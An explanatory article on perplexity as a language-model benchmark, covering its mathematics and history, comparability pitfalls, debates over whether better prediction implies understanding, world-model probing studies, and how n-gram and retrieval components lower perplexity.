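# Perplexity as a language-model benchmark, and whether it rewards surface statistics or understanding

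## What is perplexity, and how is it used as a benchmark?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each thing that might come next. Perplexity combines those probabilities, over a text the model was not trained on, into a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. Speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced it in the 1970s. Evaluators have since used it for language models of every kind, from tables of word counts to the neural networks behind current chatbots, largely because they need only fresh text, without an answer key or human graders.

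### From probabilities to a score

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A routine called a tokenizer cuts the text up before the model sees it; a common word usually makes one token and a rare surname several. At each position the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these add up to one. The evaluator looks up the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and repeats this for all N tokens of the test text. The cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

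$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) expresses the same quantity as the Nth root of the inverse of the probability the model gave to the whole test text. One can also think of perplexity as the number of equally likely options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over three colours has a perplexity of exactly 3, whatever sequence of colours follows. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the sequence red, red, red, red, blue, because it gave a high probability to four of the five colours.

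Suppose a test text has only four tokens, and the model gave them these probabilities:

| Probability given to the actual token | Loss in nats | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 68% |

The mean loss is 1.70 nats and the perplexity is 5.46. Two thirds of the loss comes from the last token. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01, still a poor guess, the perplexity would drop to 3.07. Predicting the third token perfectly would only lower it to 5.32. Perplexity depends heavily on the tokens to which a model gives low probability, so a component that can supply a few rare names or phrases from stored text may lower it considerably.

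### The unknown floor

Even an ideal model could not reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "my neighbour's daughter is called", many names are possible, and no amount of skill will settle which one the writer chose. Let p stand for the true distribution of the text and q for the model's. Averaged over text drawn from p, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\ln p] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{p}{q}\right] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

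H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures its inherent unpredictability. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the true distribution. For a fair coin, the best possible forecaster gives each side a probability of 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, all of which is entropy. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, and the extra 0.51 is divergence.

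The lowest possible average loss is easy to calculate for coin flips, but nobody knows it for natural text, so it is hard to judge how large an improvement is. A fall in loss from 1.8 to 1.7 closes a tenth of the remaining gap if the lowest possible loss is 0.8, and half of the gap if it is 1.6.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tried to estimate the floor for English by having a person predict text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was told the right letter after each miss. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject got 89 right, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a longer experiment, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon converted the number of guesses into bounds on the entropy. When the subject knew the preceding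 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, so the upper bound was more than twice the lower. The samples came from a single biography of Jefferson, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, so the figures don't establish a floor for a modern test text.

### From speech recognition to web text

Perplexity was developed for speech recognition. Speech recognisers of the 1970s combined an acoustic model, which scored how well candidate words matched the sound, with a language model, which scored how plausible the sequence of words was. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM wanted to measure how hard a given recognition task was. In 1977, Jelinek and three colleagues used counterexamples to argue that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words that could follow a given word was an adequate measure. They proposed perplexity as a better measure of the choice a recogniser faced,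 but conceded that it also had weaknesses.

Perplexity can also be used to compare models instead of tasks, by testing each model on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin compare three n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of what followed the last n−1 words in a corpus. They trained all three on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Perplexity fell to 170 for the model that used one preceding word, and to 109 for the model that used two.

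The engineers, though, wanted fewer transcription mistakes, which they measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, wrote that much recent research had found a weaker link between perplexity and word error rate than people once thought, and they developed alternative measures that followed word error rate more closely.

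The link did not vanish, however. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld in 1998 and Klakow and Peters in 2002, two studies that writers often cite as evidence against perplexity, both reported a correlation, according to Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*. Klakow and Peters found roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which amounts to a power law:

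$$\text{WER} \approx c \cdot \text{PPL}^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α determines how much lowering perplexity reduces the error rate, and it can be small. Zeineldeen and colleagues measured it on current recognisers and found an α of 0.267 for English audiobook recordings in the range of low perplexities, so halving the perplexity would cut the error rate by about 17 percent. For spontaneous Spanish speech, α was 0.046, and the same halving would cut errors by about 3 percent. They suggest that the difference comes from how much the language model adds to the recogniser. The English language model had trained on about 80 times as much text as the recogniser's own transcripts contained, compared with about six times as much for the Spanish one.

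In another experiment, the team sharpened or flattened one language model's probabilities without changing how it ranked possible next tokens, then retuned the weight the recogniser gave the model. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, but word error rate stayed between 3.71 and 3.87 percent. Part of any perplexity score therefore reflects how confident a model is, which may matter little to the task.

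Research on language models outside speech settled on shared public texts. The first standard was a portion of the Penn Treebank, about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles, with the vocabulary cut to 10,000 words and every other word replaced by a single "unknown" marker. In 2016 Stephen Merity and colleagues released WikiText-103, about 103 million words from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated highly. These articles are long enough for a model to benefit from remembering what came many sentences earlier. Four years later, the research group EleutherAI assembled a far larger collection, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile*. It contains 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including court opinions, biomedical papers, computer code and chat logs. They set aside 0.1 percent of it for testing, which still came to more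 than a gibibyte, and warned that some documents might appear in both the training and test portions despite their efforts to remove duplicates. The presence of test material in the training data, called contamination, makes a model's perplexity look better than it should.

### Why two perplexities may not be comparable

The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out that perplexities alone don't show which of two models is better. One also needs to know how the evaluator prepared the text, how large the vocabulary was and how much context the model had. Accuracy is easier to compare, since 90 percent on a test is better than 60 percent on the same test.

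The tokenizer affects perplexity because the loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a text, so that each has a total loss of 3,000 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 3.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 20.1. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 1,250 tokens, its loss is 2.4 nats per token and its perplexity is 11.0, even though it predicted the text no better than the first.

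Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to report bits per byte. The method divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same whatever the tokenizer, and converts nats to bits:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L_T}{L_B} \cdot \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Here L_T is the length of the text in tokens and L_B is its length in bytes. Both models in the example score 1.08 bits per byte. Across the Pile, OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a loss of 1.70 nats per token corresponds to about 0.72 bits per byte.

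Bits per byte does not correct for differences in how predictable texts are. Legal boilerplate has lower entropy than poetry, so a model may score better on boilerplate even when its score there is further above the lowest achievable one. For this reason, Gao and colleagues caution against directly comparing a model's perplexity on different parts of the Pile.

Context length also affects perplexity, since a token is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available. Cutting a book into short windows worsens the score because the model starts each window without the earlier text. The common practice of joining unrelated documents end to end also gives a different score from scoring each document separately, which is what the Pile team did. Even smaller conventions can have large effects. When Zeineldeen and colleagues used a newline to mark the end of a sentence for one of Alibaba's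 Qwen2 models, its perplexity per word fell from 355.5 to 167.4, while the word error rate stayed at 4.42 percent.

### Tests with right answers

Jurafsky and Martin advise confirming any improvement in perplexity on a real task. For today's general-purpose models, that task is usually a set of questions or instructions with a definite standard of success. Three such tests recur in the research on perplexity.

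MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25 percent right on average. Some of the questions are faulty, and some now appear in training data.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A typical problem takes two to eight steps. The model writes out a solution, and the evaluator checks only whether the final number is right.

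IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model follows instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. It has about 500 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. The score can be either the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction or the share of individual instructions followed.

By 2024, leading models scored close to the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K, so the two tests are now mainly useful for comparing smaller or experimental models.

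A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can use the very probabilities from which perplexity comes. The evaluator shows the model a question with its options lettered A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. Say the model gives A 0.20, B 0.31, C 0.28 and D 0.06, with the remainder on other tokens. The answer is B. If B is correct the loss on that token is 1.17 nats and the model earns the mark; if C is correct the loss is 1.27 and the model earns nothing. A tenth of a nat separates the two cases. In the other direction, a model could raise B from 0.31 to 0.95 and improve its loss greatly without gaining a single mark. (Some evaluators score the full wording of each option instead, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and often dividing by its length.)

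Accuracy and perplexity can rank two models in opposite orders. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simplified model that chooses between two answers and always puts the same probability on its choice. By their formula, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident has a loss of 0.47 nats. One that is right 85 percent of the time and always 85 percent confident has a loss of 0.42. Anyone selecting by perplexity would pick the less accurate model, because the other model's confident mistakes add so much to its loss.

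A model may choose the correct sentence based on the wrong evidence. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If the models relied on the grammar, the difference in perplexity should come mostly from the pronoun. On this task and a similar one, the differing words accounted for at most half of the difference. A correct preference is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached it, although the result doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut, since one odd word can reasonably change what a reader expects afterwards.

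A model can predict a token well because it has worked out what the passage implies. It can also rely on surface statistics (regularities in which strings follow which) or on the same or similar text held in a table, a searchable store or its own weights. Perplexity does not distinguish between these cases. Researchers have lowered it sharply by mixing a model's predictions with n-gram counts, or with predictions drawn from the most similar stored contexts, a design known as kNN-LM. "Understanding" is hard to measure directly, but problem solving, meaning reaching a correct answer that stored text does not supply, is a workable stand-in. When a model's perplexity falls, has it become better at solving problems or only at matching text, and how could an evaluator tell?

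## Why might better prediction require understanding?

Some words are hard to predict without working out what the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known example in a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* On the last page of a mystery novel, the detective is about to name the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues can narrow the next word to two or three suspects' names. Sutskever argued that a system able to do the same must have grasped something significant about the novel. He called the argument intuitive and conceded that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts the next word.

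The argument that better prediction requires understanding rests on four assumptions. First, the text must contain words that depend on what it describes, and not only on patterns common to such texts. Second, there must be no easier way to predict those words. A model might name the culprit in a detective novel without deducing it from the clues, because its training data included reviews of the novel or because the genre favours the least likely suspect. Third, training with limited data and computing power must be enough for the model to learn to make the deduction. Fourth, making the deduction must count as understanding, at least in the working sense of problem solving.

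### Prediction and compression

A related argument is that a program can compress a text only by exploiting its regularities, and that finding the deeper ones takes intelligence. This was the reasoning behind Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence and Hutter's 2006 prize for compressing Wikipedia, both recounted in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026).

Any language model can serve as a compressor through a method called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. The final slice is as wide as the probability the model gave to the whole text. The number of bits needed to pick it out is approximately

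$$\text{bits} \approx -\log_2 q(w_1 \ldots w_N) = \frac{N L}{\ln 2}$$

A decoder with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text. The four-token example in the previous section takes about 9.8 bits. Raising the last token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts that to 6.5 bits. Lowering the loss and shortening the expected file are therefore the same goal, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) points out.

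Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far this extends beyond text by using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of images and recordings of speech. It reduced the images to 43.4 percent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. Chinchilla had evidently learned to pick up very general patterns. However, these percentages exclude the size of the model itself, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

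The equivalence between prediction and compression also covers programs much cruder than language models. Delétang and colleagues point out that one can turn any compressor, including gzip, into a text generator. Gzip saves space largely by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. Such generators predict poorly compared with modern language models, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), but they do predict by matching strings. Compression is another way of measuring prediction, so it can't provide independent evidence that good prediction takes understanding.

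### Perfect prediction and small improvements

Sutskever's argument is most persuasive for a perfect predictor, one that matches the true distribution in every context that can occur. People keep writing new sums, programs and mystery stories, and no table could hold all their continuations, so a perfect predictor would have to compute many of them.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied simple worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence, it has recovered the full set of legal sequences. A model that is only nearly right may not have. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A model that always gives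 every column a probability of one seventh carries no information about the board, but its predictions are legal in more than 99 percent of board states because the columns are rarely full.

Real models are never perfect, and evaluators compare them by small differences in perplexity. How much a difference reveals depends on how often understanding matters to the next token. If a change improves a share f of the tokens by an average of g nats each, the new perplexity is

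$$\text{PPL}_{\text{new}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{-fg}$$

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and one token in 10,000 depends on a deduction. Learning to make the deduction raises that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Another change improves the prediction of stock phrases by 0.05 nats on a fifth of all tokens, which is a slight gain per token, equivalent to raising a probability from 0.40 to 0.42.

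| Change | Share of tokens | Gain on each | Fall in mean loss | New perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 1 in 10,000 | 2.20 nats | 0.00022 nats | 9.998 |
| Stock phrases | 1 in 5 | 0.05 nats | 0.01 nats | 9.90 |

The stock phrases lower the loss about 45 times as much as the deduction does. The deduction would have to determine about one token in 220 to lower the loss by the same amount.

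The frequency of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and understanding may help more often than that. A model that keeps track of who is in the room could predict many pronouns, names and verbs slightly better. A defender of Sutskever's argument could add that once a model has learned the stock phrases, any further progress has to come from harder material. That is plausible for a single network in long training, and across ordinary models lower loss tends to accompany better task scores. It is less plausible when someone adds a component built to match stored text. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, so it is also hard to tell when the easy improvements have all been made.

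### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reject the argument even for a perfect predictor. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. A language model trains on expressions alone, so in their view it cannot learn the relation, however much text it sees.

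Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in response to similar wording. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't connect the words to any objects, so it has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

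Bender and Koller make the same point about computer code. In their example, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without being shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute one. They grant that some of this code contains tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret those tests would have some of the missing information about what programs do.

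The story combines a definition with a forecast. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, under the definition, a translation system could have a rich internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, and still operate without meaning if it had built that model from text. No experiment on text-trained models could refute that claim, and it could hold even if those models solve problems. The forecast is that the octopus will eventually fail, because people always find new things to talk about and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is directly relevant to problem solving, but it assumes that a predictor can only match wording. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, but they are also trained on images, human feedback and the results of running code, so their answers don't settle what text alone can teach.

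Several philosophers and computer scientists have disputed the premise that text lacks meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a model could learn nothing about the world from random marks, but argues that human language differs because people produce it while dealing with the world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews other replies. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations between a system's internal states, and on that view text alone can teach a model a good deal of it. Søgaard argues that even reference, the link between a word and a thing, can probably be learned from text, because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and senses.

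Some evidence supports Søgaard's view. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can closely align a text model's internal representations with those of a separately trained vision model. The octopus would still never have seen a coconut, but it might have placed "coconut" correctly in relation to "palm", "shell" and "throw".

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), a formal analysis by William Merrill and colleagues, partly supports both sides. According to the 2026 review's summary, a learner can reproduce meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is transparent in a strong sense, but the task can become uncomputable if the same expression can take different values in different contexts, as "here" and "she" do. The result concerns what a learner can achieve in principle and leaves open how much a model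 learns from ordinary text.

### Looking inside a predictor

Games and maps allow a direct test, because the researcher knows the true state of the world at every step. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board, only lists of moves encoded as 60 distinct tokens, which did not indicate which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, against 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded all games beginning with one of the four possible opening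 moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then looked for the board state in the network's internal activations. They used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from those activations, in this case whether a square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares. On a network with random weights, its error rate never fell below about 25 percent.

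A powerful probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations, so they also edited the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Stored sequences cannot easily explain this, since such boards never occurred in training.

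Later work has mostly supported the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a much simpler, linear probe could read the board if it classed discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, concluded that seven different language models had learned the board layout. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, raised a fair objection to all probe scores: the input may already reveal much of the answer. In Othello, one can guess the state of many squares from the move list without tracking which discs were flipped. The claim still has support when probe scores are compared with that baseline, and the support is strongest when discs are classed as "mine" or "yours".

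Othello-GPT even keeps track of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this partly to computation that helps predict later moves, and partly to circuits that serve several purposes.

### When good predictions hide a bad map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result with taxi routes. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random variations in street length, and one from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path between two unseen endpoints in 97 percent of cases.

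To test whether the networks had a coherent map, the team compared different routes to the same intersection that had the same final destination. The same continuations should be possible from there, however the taxi arrived. A true map scores 1 on this test, and none of the networks scored above 0.50. The team also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan's real street map, so random errors alone could not explain the result.

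In a follow-up paper, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' internals and partly overturned that interpretation. The random-walk network did contain an accurate map, since they could reliably identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its activations. When they edited its internal position, it usually chose the correct turn for the new location. They traced the illegal turns to moments when the network no longer represented its position correctly, typically late in a long ride and still far from the destination. Continually reinforcing the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

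The networks trained on shortest routes had no such map. The detour column below comes from the first study, in which Vafa and colleagues replaced an average of one turn in ten with the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same-place test | Valid routes with detours | Intersections reliably identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
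| Shortest, with variations | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The three networks are equally accurate at predicting legal turns. Random walks take a taxi through odd places and along odd routes, so predicting them well seems to require knowing the map. Shortest routes are more regular, so a network can predict them well with less knowledge of the map.

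In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's predictions implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

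Part of the failure arose because the team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton*. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received. With two positions, the network's activations encoded the gravitational force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, they encoded the shape of the ellipse equally well but the force less precisely, at about 0.9. The network given 100 positions was fitting a curve, as Kepler did. It made the more accurate forecasts, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have favored the network that encoded the force less precisely.

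Training a network on prediction can produce an internal representation of a game board, a street map or a law of motion, but a good score doesn't prove that the network has one. What it learns depends on which regularities its data and design make useful, and sometimes a shortcut predicts as well or better.

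## How do count-based and retrieval components lower perplexity?

One way to give a language model a shortcut is to leave its network unchanged and mix its predictions with those of a second component that looks things up in stored text. If the network gave a token the probability p₀ and the lookup component gave it q, the combined model uses

$$p = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)\,p_0$$

The interpolation weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Researchers usually pick the value that gives the lowest perplexity on a separate validation text.

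The component can lower perplexity even if it is useless most of the time. It can raise the loss on a token by at most −ln(1−λ), which is 0.29 nats at a λ of 0.25, and this happens when it gives the actual token a probability of zero. The possible reduction has no such limit. If the network gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the component gives it 1, the mixture gives it 0.26 and the loss falls by 3.25 nats, enough to offset the increase from 11 tokens the component missed entirely. In the four-token example from the first section, a component that gives the last token a probability of 1 and the other three zero would lower perplexity from 5.46 to 3.01, although three of the four predictions would get worse.

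### Counting short sequences

An n-gram model calculates each probability from two counts, one with the candidate token and one without it:

$$q(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1}\,w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, give an example that is useful for comparing the methods. A Wikipedia passage about a New Zealand rugby team that toured Britain in 1888–89 contains the words "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". Suppose the whole corpus consists of these four fragments, which come from their training text:

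| Stored fragment | Next word | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Warbrick had a lasting impact on the | development | the same rugby tour |
| Glebe immediately made a big impact on the | district | a sports club |
| others contend that his impact on the | game | a cricketer |
| The series has had a significant impact on the | development | a video game series |

If each word is a token, a 3-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, "on the", which occurs four times. "Development" follows it twice and gets a probability of 0.5, while "district" and "game" each follow it once and get 0.25. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words, "significant impact on the", which occurs only once and is followed by "development", so "development" gets a probability of 1 and every other word gets 0.

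If the passage had continued with "district", the 5-gram model would have given that word a probability of zero, making the perplexity of the entire text infinite. The usual remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest word of the context when a count is zero and counts again. The shorter context "impact on the" gives "district" a probability of 0.25. But "development" still has its probability of 1 from the longer context, and "game" also gets 0.25, so the total is at least 1.5. A backoff model therefore has to discount the probabilities from longer contexts so that the total, including words found only in shorter contexts, is 1.

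Another remedy is to blend the predictions from contexts of all lengths. The text compressor in *Nacrith* (2026) combines a neural network with an n-gram model. In its n-gram model, a context that has occurred k times gets a weight of k/(k+5), and the rest of the weight goes to shorter contexts. A context that has occurred once gets a sixth of the weight, and one that has occurred 95 times gets 95 percent.

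Longer contexts are more informative but rarely recur. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit at an n of 4 or 5, and illustrates the problem with "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model uses only "city in", so it can't use "London" to narrow the answer to England or Europe. Neural networks can use far more of the preceding text, and as the networks grow, their predictions resemble short n-gram estimates less. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), the rank correlation with 5-gram estimates was 0.57 for a 70-million-parameter model from EleutherAI's Pythia family and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion parameters.

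Counts of short word sequences add little to neural language models. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed an ordinary n-gram model into a neural one, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell by 0.2.

### Matching the longest ending

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made counts useful again by removing the limit on n and counting in far more text. Its ∞-gram model uses the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. In the four fragments, "made a significant impact on the" never occurs, but "a significant impact on the" appears in the sentence about the video game series. The next word there is "development", so the ∞-gram gives it a probability of 1. This is a 6-gram estimate because it uses five matching words and the word being predicted.

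The ∞-gram model backs off to a shorter context only when the longer one is missing from the corpus, so it uses the same match length for every candidate word, and the probabilities add up to 1 without discounting. Some can still be zero, so the model has no usable perplexity of its own and has to be mixed with another model.

A table of counts for sequences of every length would be impossibly large. Even the 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted texts are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Two of them, ana and anana, begin with "an", so "an" occurs twice. Entries that begin with the same string are always next to each other, so counting them only requires finding the first and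 the last. A search that keeps halving the list can find each in about 40 steps, even among a trillion entries.

The array for RedPajama, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus of web pages, books and code, took two days to build and takes up 10 terabytes of disk. Counting a string in it takes less than 20 milliseconds, whether the string has two tokens or a thousand. The program finds the longest match by trying different lengths, since if one ending occurs in the corpus, all shorter ones do too.

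Liu and colleagues then measured how often the ∞-gram predicts what people write. They took 50 documents from each part of the Pile's validation set and counted a prediction as right if the model gave the actual token a probability above 0.5. With the Pile's training text as the corpus, the ∞-gram was right for 47 percent of tokens, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Its accuracy rose with the length of the match, exceeding 75 percent when the match was at least 15 tokens long.

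Predictions are also more accurate when the corpus contains only one continuation of the matching string than when it contains several. More than half of the tokens had a single continuation, which was right 75 percent of the time. That implies a success rate below 20 percent for the remaining tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore used two interpolation weights, one for each case, and tuned both on the validation set.

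### Finding similar contexts

The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues searches for contexts similar to the current one, even if their wording differs. To build the datastore it searches, they ran a trained network over a text once and, at every position, saved the next token and the network's internal activations, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the context so far. WikiText-103 yields 103 million such pairs.

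When predicting, the system computes the same kind of list for the new context and searches the datastore for the 1,024 nearest entries. If f(x) stands for the new context's activations, kᵢ for a stored list, vᵢ for the token saved with it and d for the squared distance between two lists, the probability of a token w is

$$q(w \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = w} e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))}}$$

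Both sums run over the retrieved neighbours. Each neighbour adds weight to the token that followed it, and that weight shrinks exponentially with the neighbour's distance. Tokens that follow none of the neighbours get zero weight.

In the rugby example, the sentence about Warbrick, who organised the tour, received a weight of 0.998. The sentence about Glebe received 0.00012, so its squared distance was about 9 greater than that of the Warbrick sentence. The sentence about the video game series, the only one the ∞-gram would use, received less than a millionth. Its wording is the closest to the test passage, but it was the furthest of the four when measured by the network's activations.

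The network alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124. At a weight of 0.25, the three components would change it as follows:

| Component | Source of the prediction | q | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-gram | all four fragments | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ∞-gram | the video game series | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| kNN-LM | the rugby tour | 0.998 | 0.34 |

A match lowers the loss on this token by the same amount, about one nat, whether or not the matched sentence is relevant.

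On the WikiText-103 test set, the kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, with a λ of 0.25. The datastore held only the network's own training text, so the gain didn't come from new information. A larger datastore of about 3 billion tokens produced a larger gain, lowering the perplexity of a network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia from 19.59 to 13.73. Training the network on all 3 billion tokens gave a worse result, 15.17.

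The datastore has to suit the test text to lower perplexity. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2 7B a datastore of mathematics textbooks. The model's perplexity on such textbooks fell from 7.90 to 7.23, but on Wikipedia text it rose from 10.63 to 11.33. The lowest weight they tried for the datastore was 0.1, so it affected the model's predictions even when it didn't help. They also found that the gains from retrieval mostly failed to carry over to reasoning tests.

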